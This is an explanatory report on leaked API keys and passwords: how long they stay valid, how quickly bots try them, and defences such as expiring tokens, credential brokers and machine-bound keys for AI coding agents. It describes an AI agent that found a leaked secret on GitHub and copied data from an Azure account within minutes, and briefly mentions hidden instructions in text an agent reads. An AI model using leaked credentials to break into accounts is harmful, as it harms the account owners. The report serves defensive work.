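Truffle Security found 929 leaked AWS keys that AWS had already quarantined, some of them more than three years earlier. All of them could still be used to log in (Help Net Security, *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*, 2026). Quarantine limits what a stranger can do with a leaked key, and AWS extended these limits to more actions after seeing new kinds of attack (Clark, *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, 2024). But The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that quarantined keys still give an attacker enough access to do serious damage.

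AWS has a reasonable motive for stopping short of revocation, since it can't tell whether a key belongs to an abandoned experiment or to a hospital's booking system. However, the 929 keys show that many owners don't revoke their keys themselves after a warning.

#### Keys for AI services

Truffle Security's archive contained 30,437 leaked tokens issued by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and nearly all of them had stopped working. Google's record is worse, with 31,374 Gemini keys in the same archive still working. Their median leak date was February 2025, well over a year before the test.

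The most direct evidence on how well OpenAI and Anthropic revoke leaked keys comes from decoy keys that Stony Brook University researchers planted in public Docker images. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that strangers spent the entire balance on both companies' keys, so neither company had disabled them in time. But the researchers published many of the images on Docker Hub, which GitHub's partner program doesn't cover. The companies might have disabled the same keys sooner if the keys had leaked on GitHub.

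Truffle Security is now asking issuers to deal with old leaks as well as new ones. On its blog, *The Dig*, it announced a program to revoke 1.4 million working secrets with the help of issuers, naming Hugging Face, Notion, Vercel and Twilio among others. It has also announced a collaboration with Google Cloud.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

If the issuer doesn't intervene, a leaked secret often works for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 percent in January 2026.

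In the second year, owners or issuers disabled only about one in 12 of the secrets that were still working when it began. At that rate, it would take nearly eight more years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

In 2023 Truffle Security tracked newly leaked keys for 31 days and found that developers had revoked 25 percent of them by the end. Its report is titled *most publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, but a month is too short to show that an owner will never act. GitGuardian found that only about 30 percent of secrets from 2022 had been revoked after two to three years. If the two groups are similar, few owners revoke a key after the first month.

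GitGuardian's figures cover only secrets that it could test and that worked when it found them. A token that npm or PyPI revoked within seconds might never be counted, so 64 percent is probably too high for leaked secrets in general, though it is fair for those that survive their first few hours.

According to eSecurity Planet, Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete leaked AWS key pairs and found 88 percent still active. Help Net Security applies the 88 percent to all 64,024 leaked AWS keys that Truffle Security verified, but using a key requires both halves of the pair, and the researchers presumably didn't have both for most of them. Only 14 percent of the keys they tested had ever been rotated.

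The median working credential in Truffle Security's GitHub archive had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. These ages don't show how long a typical leaked secret keeps working, because secrets that owners revoked quickly aren't in the count.

### Why teams delay

GitGuardian blames delays in revoking leaked secrets on the difficulty of replacing them. By the time a secret leaks, a team may have copied it into build systems, several repositories, container images and a supplier's settings, and may not have a list of those places. Revoking the secret could break any of them, so the team postpones the decision, which GitGuardian describes as choosing to "do nothing".

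Automation makes this worse. Dylan Ayrey, who runs Truffle Security, argues that a key used in an automated process gets copied and reused well beyond its original purpose, and often still exists after everyone has forgotten about it. An agent that writes a database password into a test file, a settings file and its own notes creates three more places to check.

Some owners don't know their secrets have leaked. GitGuardian has sent nearly 12 million emails to around six million developers whose secrets it found in public, but a warning sent to a developer's personal address may never reach the employer whose system the key opens.

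Teams also rank their alerts, and many start with the secrets that a scanner has confirmed still work. GitGuardian calculates that a team that handled only confirmed secrets would miss 46 percent of the critical ones, mostly because no automatic test exists for them. The figure relies on GitGuardian's own severity ratings. The hotel's database password could easily be one of the missed secrets, since a scanner may have no way to test it.

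Organisations can be slow to revoke leaked secrets even when they have good reason to act quickly. In May 2026, Truffle Security found that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had leaked a GitHub key. Ayrey says the key gave access to the code in every repository of one of the agency's GitHub organisations and allowed changes to security settings there. It was revoked within 24 hours of Truffle Security's test. But Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* reports that other credentials from the same leak still worked days after the journalist Brian Krebs had reported it.

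### How soon strangers try a leaked key

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis ran the Stony Brook experiment, the newest measurement of how quickly strangers find leaked keys. Over four months they published 300 copies of a common web server image on eight registries, without advertising them. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the first round they put 100 images on Docker Hub. The median time from publication to the first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds, and the fastest was under eight seconds. Bots had tried 93 percent of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Almost none of the bots ran the software in the images. They probably read each image's build history to guess which part held credentials, then downloaded only that part.

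The first use of a leaked key isn't always an attack. Almost every bot first checked with AWS whose key it was, and about half of the IP addresses did nothing more. In a smaller test on GitHub, the SANS Internet Storm Center received alerts within minutes, and nearly all the activity came from a single company. Some of this activity may come from security firms checking for leaks, so the time to first use is the earliest that misuse could begin.

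Attackers then used the OpenAI keys in short bursts after each image appeared, before leaving them alone for weeks. About a month after the last one, someone sent 143 requests through a single key in less than a day and emptied the account. Attackers drained the Claude keys' balance in one day, after the researchers updated the images on day eight. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that whoever tested the keys resold them to buyers who used them later.

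On GitHub, the delay seems to be a little longer. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports an experiment with 75 private repositories, each containing a working AWS key. Codatus made the repositories public in groups of 15, for five lengths of time ranging from one minute to 12 hours. The first outside contact came after six minutes, close to Truffle Security's estimate of five. But making a private repository public differs from pushing a new commit to a public one, and an older test suggests that attackers can be faster. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes an attack that ended less than four minutes after the key became public.

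AI agents have shortened the next stage, from finding a key to using it. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an agent running on ARTEX searched public GitHub, found an application's secret and logged in to the owner's Azure account. Five minutes after the search began, it was copying data from the account's secrets store. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but the agent corrected them within about 28 seconds, with no human help. The five minutes doesn't include the time the secret had already been public, which could have been years.

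### Which secrets can revocation save in time?

Automated revocation can beat attackers. PyPI often disables a reported token within seconds, while attackers' bots on GitHub seem to need minutes. This works only if the token has a recognisable format, the host scans the place where it leaked, and the issuer revokes it. Attackers would probably reach the same token first in a Docker image, because half of the AWS keys left in images were accessed in under a minute and nobody reports Docker leaks to the issuer as quickly.

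Neither defenders nor attackers have a clear advantage when an AWS key leaks. AWS can restrict the key within half a minute, but the owner still has to revoke it, and if the owner sees the warning an hour later, someone else may already have used the key.

In the Stony Brook experiment, a person would have had more time to revoke the keys to AI services. An owner who revoked the OpenAI keys the next morning would have kept most of the money, because the buyers waited for weeks. But this was only one experiment, and other buyers could act sooner.

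Database passwords are the worst case, because no issuer can disable them and the survival figures suggest that owners rarely do. None of these experiments planted a database password, so it is unknown how quickly strangers try a leaked one.

Software that companies run on their own servers has the same weakness. GitGuardian collected leaked API tokens for n8n, a tool that connects a company's databases, AI services and other systems. The Hacker News' *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed Live Instances to Credential Theft* (2026) reports that 321 of the 896 servers GitGuardian could reach (36 percent) accepted at least one leaked token. Each server issues its own tokens, so only its owner can revoke them. An n8n token may also let an attacker use other credentials stored on the server.

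### Credentials that expire

A leaked credential that expires quickly needs revoking only until it expires, if at all. AWS recommends replacing permanent keys with temporary credentials, which a program receives after proving its identity to AWS and which stop working after a set time. AWS says exposed long-term credentials are the most common way in for attackers in the incidents its response team handles. Some package registries offer a similar arrangement called trusted publishing, in which a build server proves its identity instead of storing a token.

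Expiry won't stop the fastest bots. If a token lasts an hour and the agent pushes it in the first minute, a bot that arrives 51 seconds later can still use it for most of the hour. Expiry does limit the damage to that hour, whereas most of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 were still usable after three years or more.

Expiry helps more with several of the leaks that agents cause. Claude Code may save a command containing a token to its settings file on Monday, and the developer may not commit that file until Friday. An agent's notes can sit in the project folder for weeks. A one-hour token in either file would expire before anyone published it.

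The program must still prove its identity to get a temporary credential, and whatever it uses as proof can leak too. In Microsoft's case, the leaked secret was the application's own login, which gave access to the store where the company kept its other secrets.

### References instead of values

Many teams keep secrets in a secrets manager and put only references to them in the code, so a commit exposes a name such as `$DB_PASSWORD` instead of the password.

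The agent can still read the password if it runs commands in an environment where the program has loaded it. A command that prints the environment variables would show the password, and the agent might copy it somewhere else.

People also copy secrets. In GitGuardian's data for 2025, 28 percent of companies' incidents involved secrets found only outside the code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian suggests that companies are moving secrets out of the code and into managers, then pasting them into chats. A secrets manager makes rotation easier because every program that uses it gets the new value from one place, but people who rely on a copy will lose access unless they are told about the change.

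### A broker that adds the credential for the agent

A broker goes further by keeping the secret out of the agent's environment. The user stores the credential with the broker and links it to one service's address. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the broker adds it before forwarding the request to that service. The agent therefore can't print the secret or stage it with `git add .`.

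*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes it. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, one using the vault to access GitHub and the other to access a public economic data service.

The researchers wrote 16 checks and set the expected result of each in advance. One check required a request to GitHub to succeed although the code contained no credential, and it did. This showed that the sandbox had a network connection, since one without a connection would also leak nothing. Looking inside the sandbox, the researchers found no sign of the credential in the 20 environment variables or in the requests that the code prepared, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed.

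They also sent requests to three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive, and the vault did not add the credential to those requests. Requests to OpenAI failed for lack of a login, as they should have, even while the GitHub connection was active. All 16 checks passed.

One connection failed because the economic data service expects its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to send it in a header, a separate part of the request. The service rejected the request, and no secret leaked. The researchers scored this separately from the security checks, so it doesn't appear as a failure among the 16. It is a small example of the extra work brokers create, since somebody has to configure each service correctly.

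The evaluation is a demonstration by the product's maker, and the researchers warn against treating its 16 hand-picked checks as a pass rate. They looked for credentials in known formats, and didn't test what happens if a service redirects a request elsewhere or an attacker takes control of the approved service. They also didn't check how the vault stores or encrypts secrets, how quickly it can rotate them, or whether secrets end up in an agent's commits when it works on a software project.

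A broker does little to limit what an agent can do with its access. The researchers used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for hidden instructions in text that the agent reads fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent that can't see the GitHub credential can still use it to delete a repository.

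A vault that holds every credential is an attractive target. In June 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for apps on its platform, and advised users to replace them. The product also works by adding headers to web requests, but database programs generally don't connect that way, so the hotel's database password would need a different solution. That password is the hardest to recognise, and no issuer will revoke it. Some secrets managers can create a temporary database user for each task, which would give the agent a password that soon expires.

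### Keys that can't leave the machine

Brokers hide a secret from the agent, but the secret still works for anyone who steals it. *Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 proposal by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, is meant to remove this weakness by adapting passkeys, which let people log in with a key that stays in their phone or computer.

Under the proposal, a separate program on the developer's machine creates a different key for each service and stores it in the computer's security chip. The developer approves a written list of what the agent may do, for which services and until when. When the agent needs to push code, the program checks the list and signs the request. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the key in the chip. If the agent committed that token, a stranger couldn't use it, even within the first minute.

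Actions that the developer has marked as risky, such as publishing a package, need approval each time, perhaps on a phone. For git, the program can supply a separate token for each remote, so the developer's machine no longer needs to store a login that works everywhere.

Ganesan hasn't built or tested the design, but judges from reasoning about five recent incidents that it would have blocked three, including the Shai-Hulud malware, and contained the other two. An administrator on the machine could defeat one of its main checks, and developers may approve requests without reading them, as some already do with Claude Code's prompts. Services would also have to accept the new kind of login. For those that don't, the program would use ordinary tokens and hide them from the agent, as a broker does.

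Most of these proposals concern the credentials that an agent uses for its own work. The hotel site also needs a payment key and a database password to run. The developer can keep those on the live server and give the agent a test payment key that can't charge anyone and a database with no real bookings. In the Stony Brook experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. Bots tested the keys they found, but nobody spent money through the restricted ones.
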